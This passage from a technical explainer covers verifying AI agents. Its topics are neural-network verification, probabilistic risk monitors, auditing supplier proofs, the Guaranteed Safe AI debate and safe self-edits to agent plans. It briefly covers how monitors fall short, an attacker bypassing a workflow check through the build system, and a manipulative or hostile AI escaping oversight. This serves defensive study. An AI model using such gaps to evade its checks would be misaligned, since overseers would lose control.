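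Sometimes no combination is tight enough. The tool can then split the problem into two cases at a neuron. Either `x − 50` is negative and `h2` is 0, or it isn't and `h2` is `x − 50`. Neither case contains a maximum, so only linear algebra is left. But *n* undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons, so the method depends on using the bounds to discard most cases early. An exact solver uses the same idea, representing each undecided neuron by a yes-or-no variable and searching for the true maximum of `y`. Given enough time, it returns either a proof or an input that breaks the property, with no false alarms.

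### How large a network can tools verify?

Neural network verification tools compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formulas in terms of the input with case splitting, runs on a graphics processor, and uses an exact solver for smaller networks. On the main problems, it proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, solved 2,437 in all. SobolBox samples inputs, so its "proofs" are only well-informed guesses. It gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

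One set of the competition's problems comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system related to the ACAS X system described earlier. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons and uses five numbers describing the two aircraft to choose a turn. Early tools took from seconds to days to check a single property, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but these sizes mean little without knowing how many inputs the property covers. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, appears in problems that change as little as one pixel of one picture. Most of the image problems are local in this way: they test whether slightly altering a particular picture can change the answer, so a proof for 100 pictures doesn't cover the next one. Properties that must hold for every possible input were paired with far smaller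 networks. For instance, a set of safety problems for controllers used networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify because they multiply together values computed from the input. The competition's dedicated transformer problems use two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. The models classify only about 60% of pictures correctly, and the property being verified lets each colour value change by at most 1/255. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the small models in the customer-service study, has over 260,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these transformers.

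Even with a much faster tool, developers would still have to decide what to prove. For a picture, "almost the same input" means small changes to the pixels. With text, a customer can rewrite a whole message without changing its meaning, or reverse the meaning by changing one word. The competition's text problems avoid this difficulty by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The developers generate variations of the sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and ask whether a network with 4,000 parameters classifies every point in the box correctly. A proof covers only that small network, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

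Network verification therefore suits the shop only if the shop uses a small network for a narrow judgement. A verification tool could then prove, for example, that faint noise in a particular photograph can't change the network's answer from "undamaged" to "damaged", assuming that the tool handles rounding correctly. The proof wouldn't establish that the photograph shows the customer's own parcel.

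### Calculating the probability of a bad run

Model checkers can also work with probabilities. A Markov decision process is a state graph in which an agent chooses an action in each state and the next state is then selected at random. Once a fixed policy determines the agent's actions, only the random transitions remain, and the checker can calculate the probability of ever reaching a bad state by solving a system of equations.

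Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used this method with a language model as the policy. Their tool prompts the model with a description of the current state, then adds every state that could follow the chosen action to a graph. It repeats this until no new states appear, then passes the graph to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The tool uses only the model's answers, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

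The team tried five open language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three toy tasks, and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, an agent crosses a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways. Four of the language models had a 96% to 98% probability of falling into the water, compared with 18% for the reinforcement learning policy. In a taxi task, three of the five were certain to run out of fuel. In a simple stock market, one model had a 15% probability of going bankrupt, three never went bankrupt, and the search for the fifth timed out after five hours.

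The fifth model on the lake, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because it could reach only four squares and the goal is six moves from the start. The size of its graph fits a policy of answering "up" on every square and sliding back and forth along the top edge. Its zero probability of falling in is the probabilistic version of a rule that holds because nothing happens. The remedy is to have the checker compute the probability of success as well.

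Gross and colleagues wanted to show that the method works, and much stronger models exist now, so the restrictions matter more than the scores. The result applies to one exact wording of the prompt and one random seed, fixed so that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The model has no memory of earlier steps, and it must be queried separately for each state. One model took more than four hours on the lake, which has just 17 states. The refund agent's state would have to include the customer's message, and nobody can list all possible messages.

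The shop could sort messages into a few kinds and estimate the probabilities by measuring how the model behaves on each. If a model makes no mistakes in 100 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level.

Errors can also be related to each other. Suppose the model accepts a photograph of undamaged goods 2% of the time, and 50 customers send one. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one undeserved refund is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If some hidden factor makes the model accept either all 50 photographs or none, the probability is 2%. If no two errors occur together, it is 100%.

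Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate the worst case over all such relationships. In their example, an agent removes confidential data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A is confidential with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these are independent, the chance of a leak is:

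```
through A:   0.9 × 0.1                 = 0.09
in total:    0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2   = 0.272
```

In the worst case, the removal tool fails only when file A is confidential, so a leak through A has probability 0.1. File B is confidential only in the other runs, so the two risks add up to 0.3. If company policy forbids a risk of 0.3 or more, the agent may send the file under the first calculation but not the second.

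Finding the exact worst case requires checking every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The team therefore solves a simpler problem that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case, so an approximation error can block a harmless action but can't let a risky one through.

The method runs as a monitor that recalculates the risk before each action, though a team could do the same calculation in advance for a fixed workflow. In tests on 197 recorded sequences of computer commands and 377 other agent runs, with a risk limit of 20%, it blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and no others. Random sampling that assumed independence caught only 60% of the risky command sequences and 88% of the other risky runs. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

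These scores measure how closely the method approximates the exact calculation, not how many leaks it would prevent. The team chose the probabilities at random and left out any run with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact answer took too long to compute. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that for long runs the bound can rise to 100% even when each risk is tiny. In the example of the 50 photographs, 50 risks of 2% add up to 100% in the worst case. Using the method also requires specifying in advance what each command does to confidential data, which is impossible for an agent that writes its own scripts.

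### When the measured probabilities don't hold

Every number in such a calculation comes from past behaviour, and customers can start behaving differently. The 2% error rate applies to ordinary photographs. If somebody finds an edited picture that the model always accepts and posts it online, the error rate for that picture is 100%, and the calculated risk is no longer valid. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state the assumption that attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail. They suggest justifying it by feeding the tools only trusted inputs or training them to resist manipulation, but they don't test whether either works. The assumption is hard to defend for a shop that accepts messages and pictures from strangers.

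Honest customers can also invalidate the numbers. A new product may look damaged when it isn't, or a busy season may bring different complaints. One response is to keep measuring. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a program that logs an agent's actions, updates a Markov decision process from the observed frequencies and rechecks it with Storm as the agent works. The program can alert a person when, for example, the estimated chance of success drops too low. It is a proof of concept, and developers have to define the states by hand. It also detects a new weakness only after somebody has started exploiting it.

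Another system of this kind, ProbGuard, learns a model from recorded runs and warns of trouble before it happens. Dantas and colleagues report that it cut household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. No study in their review compares this with strict blocking on the same tasks, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

Probabilities help answer questions that guard code can't, such as how many undeserved refunds to expect in a normal month, but they are a poor basis for a limit that must hold when somebody is trying to break it. The budget test doesn't depend on probabilities, so the agent pays out no more than 500 even if every photograph the shop receives is fake and the model accepts them all.

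## Auditing a claim that an agent has been verified

Suppose the shop buys its refund agent from a supplier. The agent comes with a certificate and a machine-checked proof that it never exceeds its budget. The proof may be correct, but the shop still needs to know whether it applies to the agent that will run on the shop's server and pay through the shop's bank.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean anything. It typically includes the property as written, the assumptions about tools and users, the software that turns the code into a model, the verifier, the compiler or interpreter, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware. A proof can't reveal a fault in its own trusted base, so an auditor has to look for such faults in other ways.

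### Where faults turned up in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps several servers in agreement and has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The team read the code, disrupted the servers' network traffic and file operations, and checked whether a fault in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 faults:

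| Part of the system | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A server may carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool accepts every program if the prover crashes |

The team searched for faults for more than eight months and found no protocol errors, although it looked for them specifically. Such errors are common among the known faults of mature unverified systems, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The faults the team did find were at the edges of what had been proved, often in pieces of only a few hundred lines. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no faults in its connecting code.

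These were research prototypes, and 16 faults are too few to give reliable percentages. The study also concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may understate faults elsewhere in the trusted base. In a mailing-list reply, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with other techniques given the same resources. That comparison matters more to a manager deciding how to spend money on reliability than to an auditor, who mainly needs to know where to look for faults.

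### Assumptions about tools and users

Chapar's algorithm needs a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate could overwrite new data with old, and a lost message could keep clients from seeing later updates. The refund agent has the same weakness if a payment goes through twice after a timeout. An auditor can look for such problems with a fake bank service that replies late, replies twice, breaks off mid-reply or never replies. Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit focuses on the places where proved and unproved code meet, and detects 13 of the 16 faults.

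Many proofs also leave out memory use. One Verdi server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that crashed came from proved code, but the proof covered its results, not its memory use.

Assumptions about people are harder to test, though records can help. If most approvals in the log took two seconds, the approver probably wasn't reading the requests.

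### Breaking the program to test the property

Besides containing vacuous or mistranslated properties, a specification can leave out a property the owner needs. IronFleet's servers ignore repeated copies of a request, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include the feature. That definition is defensible, but the proof would not protect a shop that relied on it to prevent duplicate payments.

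An auditor can use the same trick. Deleting line 11 of the refund agent, `spent := spent + r`, lets the agent pay out without limit, yet P1 still holds because `spent` stays at 0. The certificate should instead cover `paid`, the previous section's ghost variable for the money that has left the shop, because the proof that `paid` never exceeds 500 fails without line 11.

This kind of test can be slow when automated. The team's tool, which disables random pieces of code, needed an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts to rediscover IronFleet's gap, depending on the function it worked on. An auditor who knows what each line is for can choose lines to delete better than random selection does.

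### From the code to the model

If the verifier worked on a model, the auditor must check how closely the model matches the code. For Agentproof, the workflow checker described earlier, Xavier and colleagues define an extracted graph as correct if it has the same steps as the code and connects two steps exactly when the code permits that transition. A missing connection is dangerous for P2, because the search may overlook a path to `pay` that avoids the human. An extra connection usually causes only a false alarm, but it can also hide a dead end by showing a way out that doesn't exist.

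Xavier and colleagues also set a good example by disclosing their assumptions and limits in statements that an auditor can check. They trust the behaviour of the agent framework, the Python runtime, the extractor, and the build pipeline that runs the check, but not the workflow definitions or the language model's outputs. They state that an attacker who controls the build system can bypass the check, and that nobody has yet tried to design a malicious workflow that evades it. Their extractor found every step and connection in 27 artificial test cases, but they point out that this doesn't measure how well it handles real workflows.

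Testing a model and its code against each other can narrow the gap between them. The proofs in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) cover a specification for software that governs agents, and random tests compare the specification with the running code. The first comparison exposed a defect in production code within 188 inputs, at a boundary between two subsystems where ordinary tests had missed it. The full suite tests seven properties with more than 10,000 inputs each and shows no disagreements. For each property, that puts the rate of disagreement below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but only for inputs like those the generator produces, and an attacker would choose inputs differently.

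Another way to check that the model matches the program is to record real runs and see whether the model allows them. If the refund agent's log contains a payment of 90 without an approval, and the model doesn't allow such a run, either the model or the program is wrong. Microsoft uses this technique on its Confidential Consortium Framework, alongside model checking and conventional tests. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that the combination uncovered serious faults in the system's consensus protocol before they affected any customer.

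Without such checks, a proof about a design gives limited assurance about the product. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* says that programmers still introduce faults when they turn that specification into production code. Antithesis sells testing tools and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the 2017 study also supports it.

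### The verifier itself

IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the message that verification had finished. If the prover crashed, the crash report came after that message, so the tool never read it. The tool then reported success and built the program, even if the program contained a plainly false statement. This could happen to any user, because the distribution paired a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries and the prover couldn't start. A separate fault made Dafny report no errors when a user interrupted it.

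None of these faults was in the core that reasons about proofs. An auditor can test for them in minutes by giving the supplier's complete set of tools a false statement to prove, then killing the prover halfway through proving a true one. Both runs should end in an error.

Verifiers can also return wrong results without crashing. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code. In one configuration, the verifier PeSCo returned "true" 46 times, and 27 of those results were wrong. The other seven never wrongly returned "true", although five of them raised false alarms. A second verifier, or a proof that a small independent program can recheck, protects against such errors.

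Sometimes no proof checker is involved. In *FM-Agent* (2026), a language model reasons about code in the style of Hoare triples. The tool found 522 new bugs, including 339 in a compiler called CCC, where simply asking a model whether the code met its specification found only 57. But if it finds no bugs, the only evidence that the program is correct is a language model's reasoning, so an auditor should treat the result as a code review.

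### The compiler and the arithmetic

Most verifiers analyse source code, so the compiler belongs to the trusted base. Suppose the supplier writes the refund agent in C and adds a test for overflow:

```
if (spent + r < spent) refuse();
```

The test relies on sums wrapping round to negative numbers when they overflow, as they do in Java. But the C standard leaves signed integer overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Since `r` is positive, the compiler can then treat the condition as always false and delete the test. If the verifier assumed that sums wrap round, it proved something about a test that isn't in the running program.

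Compilers introduce security bugs often enough that researchers have collected them in a dataset, *CISB-Bench* (2026). Compilers also contain ordinary errors. Of the faults that *FM-Agent* found in CCC, 111 make it generate incorrect code. A supplier can reduce the risk by using CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked correctness proof. For an agent written in Python, the interpreter and its libraries take the compiler's place.

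Another problem is that most proofs about neural networks treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round at almost every step, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). When a machine does many calculations in parallel, the order can change from one run to the next.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups on 100 images. They built networks to behave differently depending on how a computer carries out the arithmetic, and checked whether the verifiers detected this. Every set-up failed two of the four tests. They also proved that a method can bound the exact result correctly and still miss results that the deployed network produces. They don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they expect one would need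 strong assumptions about the machine running the network.

This matters much less when nobody has tampered with the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a tool that certifies that small changes to an image can't change a network's answer. The tool's machine-checked proof assumes exact arithmetic. On three ordinarily trained networks, a search found no false certificates for test images at the usual settings. After Murray altered the weights of one network, it remained almost as accurate, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. On the other two networks, the search refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of certificates.

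Rounding is therefore a small worry if the shop trained the network, but a serious one if the network came from a stranger. Murray also presents a method that accounts for rounding. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, but Murray acknowledges that the Python program that issues the certificates does not. The refund agent's budget test avoids rounding errors because it uses whole dollars.

### The version that runs

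A proof covers particular files. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them. To help check this, the shop can compare the cryptographic hashes on the certificate with those of its own files. A hash is a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file.

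The comparison should include source code, prompts, model parameters, library versions and settings. If someone raises the approval limit from 50 to 80 in a settings file, the source code's fingerprint stays the same but P2 no longer holds. If the supplier delivers a compiled program, the shop also needs evidence that it came from the verified source. One way to get this evidence is to compile the source again and compare the results.

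### How much of the world a model can cover

The refund agent's proofs need only a few assumptions about a bank and an approver. Some researchers want proofs with a much wider scope. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches in which a verifier shows that an AI system meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Two of its co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had earlier made a similar proposal for "provably safe" systems.

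Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the idea with the models that structural engineers use for buildings and bridges, and argues that it goes far beyond them. Dickson thinks physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied in the discussion of Dickson's post that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models.

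Another commenter doubted that this helps. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres and for friction, and they build in large margins for effects they can't model. The commenter argued that someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. A third participant answered that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out and why. This dispute matters little for most software agents, because even a complete theory of physics wouldn't let the shop predict whether its approver will read the next request.

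A harder objection concerns the specification. One commenter accepted that a developer can prove that a program behaves as intended, even under attack, but asked how anyone could prove that it harms nothing else. A series of normal requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect and every way those systems could fail. Critics of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's defence of the approach, raised the same difficulty about people, asking how one would build a model of human psychology that includes everything a manipulative AI might exploit.

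Proponents have two main replies. Martinez Suñe points out that the approach doesn't promise zero failures, since a specification can limit the probability of harm instead. This makes the goal more realistic, but the probability still has to come from a model of the world. Omohundro proposes narrower goals: software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and designs that an untrusted AI must submit with a proof. When a commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight, Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

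Neither reply gives a specification of harm in an open world, and the critics have the stronger case on that point. A critic of Ammann's post also made a weaker objection, that monitoring an AI system while it runs would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The guarantee depends on the model of the world, and monitoring can reveal when that model is wrong.

Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. That forecast has held up well, as the results on Iris showed. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve the critics' main doubts, which concern the model and the specification. Ammann similarly argues that as verification scales up, trust depends increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully.

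The British programme, Safeguarded AI, has changed course since it began in 2024. ARIA, the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, originally wanted to show that frontier AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had dropped plans to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon acquire the necessary skills.

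ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann had become director and thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. One project Dalrymple suggested is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and air traffic control.

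Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because developers can describe software and network messages far more precisely than people or ecosystems. It also has a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people.

### Questions for an auditor

The questions run roughly from the quickest to check to the slowest. After each comes an answer that should worry the auditor.

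1. Which files does the proof cover, and do their fingerprints match the files that will run? *"It covers the current release."* A release can change without a new proof.
2. What exactly is the property? *"The agent is safe."* Nobody can prove this until somebody defines "safe".
3. Did the verifier cover every run and every part of the program? *"We searched the first 20 steps and excluded two modules."* A violation may lie at step 21 or in an excluded module.
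4. What checked the proof? *"A language model reviewed it."* The supplier then has an opinion instead of a proof.
5. What happens if the tools receive a false statement, or if the prover crashes? *"We haven't tried."* The tools may report success whatever happens.
6. Which deliberate faults make the proof fail? *"None, the proof always succeeds."* The property is probably too weak, or the assumptions contradict each other.
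7. Can anything reach the payment tool without passing through the guard code? *"Only our maintenance scripts."* The proof doesn't limit what those scripts pay.
8. Did you verify the code or a model of it, and how did you compare the two? *"An engineer wrote the model from the design documents."* The model may describe what the programmer meant to write.
9. What turns the verified code into the running program, and does the proof use the same arithmetic? *"The usual compiler, and rounding is negligible."* The supplier should be able to show how large the rounding errors can become.
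10. What do you assume about tools, users and networks, and how did you test each assumption? *"We make no assumptions."* Every proof about an agent makes some, so the supplier hasn't looked for them.
11. What does the agent do when an assumption fails? *"That can't happen."* The agent may carry on paying after the proof has stopped applying.

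## When the agent changes after activation

Suppose the refund agent passes its audit in September. By December the shop has retrained the model, added vouchers, raised the budget and moved to another bank. The September proofs still hold after some of these changes but not others.

The refund agent's code is short enough that the shop can verify everything again in seconds after each change. Larger agents take longer to verify, and an agent that edits its own plan in the middle of a task may not have time to wait. Developers then need to know which changes require a new check and how much of the old result still holds.

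### What each kind of change does to a proof

Verifiers first need to know which part of the agent changed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) divides a self-improving agent into four layers: a frozen base model, a small adapter that steers it, a versioned harness of surrounding software, and a controller that decides on changes. The adapter can change every round, but the harness can change only every few rounds. The controller uses statistical tests rather than proofs about all runs to decide which changes to accept, but the division is useful for proofs too.

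**New rules or plans** change the program text, so the results of all three methods are no longer fully guaranteed. A model checker's earlier search doesn't cover steps added since. An analyser's ranges were a fixed point of the old loop, and one pass through the new loop shows whether they still are. A prover has to redo only the obligations that depend on a changed line.

**New tools** also affect all three methods. The model has no step for the new tool, the analyser worked from a shorter list of possible calls, and the prover has no contract for it. The property may be out of date as well, because whoever wrote it didn't know about the tool.

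**Altered memory or instructions** don't invalidate the proofs of P1 and P2 if they affect only what the language model proposes, because those proofs allow any proposal. They can invalidate the proofs if the guard code reads them. For example, P2 no longer holds if the agent can write "this customer is pre-approved" in its notes and line 5 checks the notes before asking the human. Developers mostly rely on tests to check the model's own memory. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that stores a lesson only after checking that it helps on related tasks, trying to find cases where it fails, and confirming that the agent can still solve earlier problems.

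**Updated weights** also don't affect the validity of proofs about the guard code. But any range computed for the old network's output no longer applies, and neither does any probability calculated from the old model's error rate.

**A changed environment** is the easiest change to miss, because the program is the same and rerunning any verification tool with the old assumptions gives the same answer. The proof still shows that the property follows from those assumptions, but one of them is now false. For instance, the new bank's payment tool may pay some refunds twice. To detect this, the shop needs a monitor or a fresh test of the payment tool.

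### Three edits to the refund agent

If the shop removes the payment action, P1 and P2 still hold, because an agent that never pays can't exceed a budget or pay without approval.

Next, suppose the shop adds vouchers. When the budget test on line 9 fails, the agent no longer refuses. It sends the customer a voucher for the same amount:

```
13      else:
14          give_voucher(r);  reply "voucher sent"
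```

All three methods can still prove P1, because it limits `spent` and a voucher doesn't change `spent`. But the agent can give away 100 at a time without limit. The shop has to decide whether vouchers count towards the 500 or have their own budget, and rewrite P1 before anyone runs a tool. The human still sees large requests, because the agent reaches line 13 only after the approval step. If the programmer had put the voucher before line 5, that would no longer be true, and P2 would also need rewriting because it mentions only payments.

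Finally, suppose the shop raises the limit on line 9 from 500 to 800. P1 as originally written is now false. The theorem prover's version, which uses a budget B in place of 500, still holds and guarantees that `spent` never exceeds 800. Whether that is good enough depends on who changed the limit and whether they had permission.

That proof also assumes that B stays the same throughout a run. Raising B doesn't break the invariant, since a total below 500 is also below 800. But if the shop lowers B to 300 when `spent` is already 400, the invariant is immediately false, even though the agent has done nothing wrong and will refuse every further request. Restarting the agent with a new budget is worse because it also resets `spent`, so the agent could pay 500 under the old budget and another 800 under the new one. To avoid this, the new version should start from the old total, and the first step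 of the proof is then to show that this total lies between 0 and the new budget.

### Gordon's rovers

Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) shows which edits to an agent's plan preserve which properties. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Gordon wanted agents that can learn while running and quickly check that they still obey such rules, once someone has stated the rules precisely, for example as "never delete a user's file".

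Each agent's plan is a finite automaton. At each step, the agent picks one of the actions allowed in its current state, observes what the other agents did, and moves to its next state. Each transition has a condition listing the combinations of actions that trigger it. The plan leaves open how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so a proof covers every choice.

The running example has three agents on another planet. A far rover is either collecting samples or delivering them to a middle rover. The middle rover is either receiving samples or delivering them to a lander. The lander is receiving, transmitting to Earth or pausing. Their combined plan has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states, and Gordon checks two properties:

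```
R1:  G (not (middle_delivers and lander_transmits))
R2:  G (far_delivers -> F lander_receives)
```

R1 is an *invariance* property, which in Gordon's usage means that a certain action or combination of actions never happens. R2 is a *response* property, meaning that a certain response always eventually follows a certain trigger. A model checker proved both properties for the original plans.

The agents then learn by making one edit at a time to their automata. An edit can delete a transition, narrow it by removing some of the actions that trigger it, widen it, or add a new one. It can also move a condition from one transition to another that leaves the same state. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete its transmit action.

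### Why deleting and narrowing are safe

Let S be the old plan, and let S′ be the plan after an edit that only deletes or narrows transitions. Take any run of S′. Each of its steps uses a transition and an action that S′ allows, and S allowed them too. The run is therefore also a run of S. Since every run of S has the property, this one has it, and so does every other run of S′:

```
runs of S′  ⊆  runs of S  ⊆  runs with the property
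```

The proof relies only on the property being a statement about all runs, so it covers R2 as well as R1. Even deleting a transition between a delivery and its receipt can't break R2 in Gordon's framework, because a run is by definition infinite. If the edit leaves an agent stuck halfway, the stuck sequence doesn't count as a run, so it can't violate any such property.

This is mathematically fine but dangerous in practice, because an agent whose every path ends in a dead end has no runs and so satisfies every property vacuously. Gordon notes that a learner must check that the edited plan still has at least one run, but leaves an efficient way to do this for later work.

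Even that check would be too weak for the refund agent. If the edit deletes `pay` and puts nothing in its place, the agent still has infinite runs, such as one in which every customer asks for 80 and the human always refuses. But the first time a request passes the budget test, the agent stops at line 10 with nothing to do, and the customer never hears back. P3 still holds for all infinite runs, because they don't include this one. The better test is whether every state the agent can reach has a next step. The dead-end check in Agentproof, the workflow checker of Xavier and colleagues, tests much the same thing.

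The edit must also leave the environment's choices alone, because deleting the transition for "the human refuses" doesn't stop the human from refusing. Gordon therefore requires plans to stay complete, so that an agent always has a next state whatever the other agents do.

### Moving and adding transitions

Some moves also preserve every invariance property. Suppose an edit moves a condition from one transition to another existing transition out of the same state, or to a loop back to that state. The agent could already take the condition's actions in that state, and the transition leads to a state it could already reach, so the edit can't make a forbidden action possible. If the move creates a transition to some other state, that state may become reachable for the first time, and the invariance properties are no longer guaranteed to hold.

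Such a move can break a response property by creating an endless loop that avoids the response. In the refund agent, a refusal takes the agent from *ask* to *reply*. Suppose an edit changes this transition so that a refusal returns the agent to *ask*, and the agent keeps asking until the human agrees. The agent performs no new action, and P1 and P2 still hold. But if the human always refuses, the customer never gets a reply, so P3 fails even though the human answers every question.

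An edit can also break P2, the rule that approval comes before payment. Suppose an edit sends refused requests from *ask* to *test*, along with approved ones. The agent reaches no new point in the program and takes no new kind of action, so a rule like "the agent never deletes an order" still holds. But the agent now pays 90 after the human has said no. Gordon's theorem about moves doesn't cover P2, which is about the sequence of events.

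Adding or widening a transition can break either kind of property. The transition may include the forbidden action, lead to a part of the plan where that action is possible, or complete a loop that never includes the required response.

All this assumes that the edit applies to one plan, either a single agent's or a joint plan that every agent follows. If each agent keeps and edits its own plan, deleting and narrowing remain safe, but moves are no longer guaranteed to be safe. Suppose the lander changes one transition so that it stays in its transmitting state when it would have switched to receiving. The middle rover, whose plan hasn't changed, enters its delivering state at the same moment. It now delivers while the lander may still be transmitting, which breaks R1. This happens because the edit creates a new combination of lander and rover actions, even though it adds no new action to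 the lander's own plan.

### Checking only what an edit can reach

For the unsafe edits, Gordon developed two kinds of shortcut. Both assume that the property held before the edit.

The first method restarts the search at the changed transition. Any new violation must pass through that transition, so the checker begins at the states where the agents could use it and skips everything earlier. Gordon shows that this misses no new violation of invariance or response properties. The guarantee doesn't extend to rules that depend on earlier events, such as "every payment follows an approval", because a search that starts in the middle may have no record of those events. P2 is a rule of this kind. A checker can handle it by storing the states that P2's automaton could have been in at each restart point.

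The second shortcut applies when an edit widens a transition in a single plan, and it checks only that transition. For an invariance property, it checks whether the added actions include a forbidden one. For a response property, it checks whether they include a trigger and whether the transition might be where the response happens. If all the old actions on the transition were responses, the new ones must be too.

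The response version can reject harmless edits. Suppose the agent replies "no" on some transition, and an edit lets it write to a log there instead. The check rejects the edit because a customer may depend on that reply. The edit is rejected even if the agent always replies one step later, because the check doesn't cover the next step.

Gordon tested these checks on randomly generated plans for three agents with 25 or 45 states each. With 45 states, the combined plan has 91,125 states. Each figure below is the average of 30 runs with 45-state plans, covering five properties:

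| Edit | Property | Full check | Search restarted at the edit | Edited transition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect one action in one agent's plan | Invariance | 0.40 s | 0.002 s | – |
| Redirect one action in one agent's plan | Response | 0.77 s | 0.09 s | – |
| Widen a transition in the joint plan | Invariance | 0.21 s | 3 microseconds | 2 microseconds |
| Widen a transition in the joint plan | Response | 2,871 s | 2,424 s | 6 microseconds |

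Gordon's headline result, a speedup of about half a billion times, comes from the last row. But the full check took 48 minutes there largely because it didn't stop at the first violation. It found an average of 12,553 violations per run and began a further search for each. A user who only wants to know whether an edit is safe could stop at the first one. In the second row, where no edit caused a violation, the full check took less than a second on plans of the same size.

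The fast check was also often wrong. It rejected 22 of the 30 edits, and 50% of its predictions were false errors (33% with 25-state plans). Gordon argues that this matters little because an agent can test a long series of edits in the time one full check takes. That is reasonable if many different edits would work. When the agent needs one particular edit, it should run the slower check if the fast one rejects it, as Gordon also suggests. The invariance check on a widened transition, by contrast, rejects an edit only when a forbidden action has become possible.

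The plans in these tests were random tables, and each edit changed a single entry. Gordon left open how to handle several edits at once, properties with deadlines, and plans that involve chance.

### Agents that repair their own plans

Belief-based agents, introduced earlier with the search robot, can now make edits of this kind while they work. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues describe a robot that patrols four waypoints. The robot has a description of what should be true before and after each action. For instance, `move(0, 1)` should take it from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1. A log records what actually happened each time.

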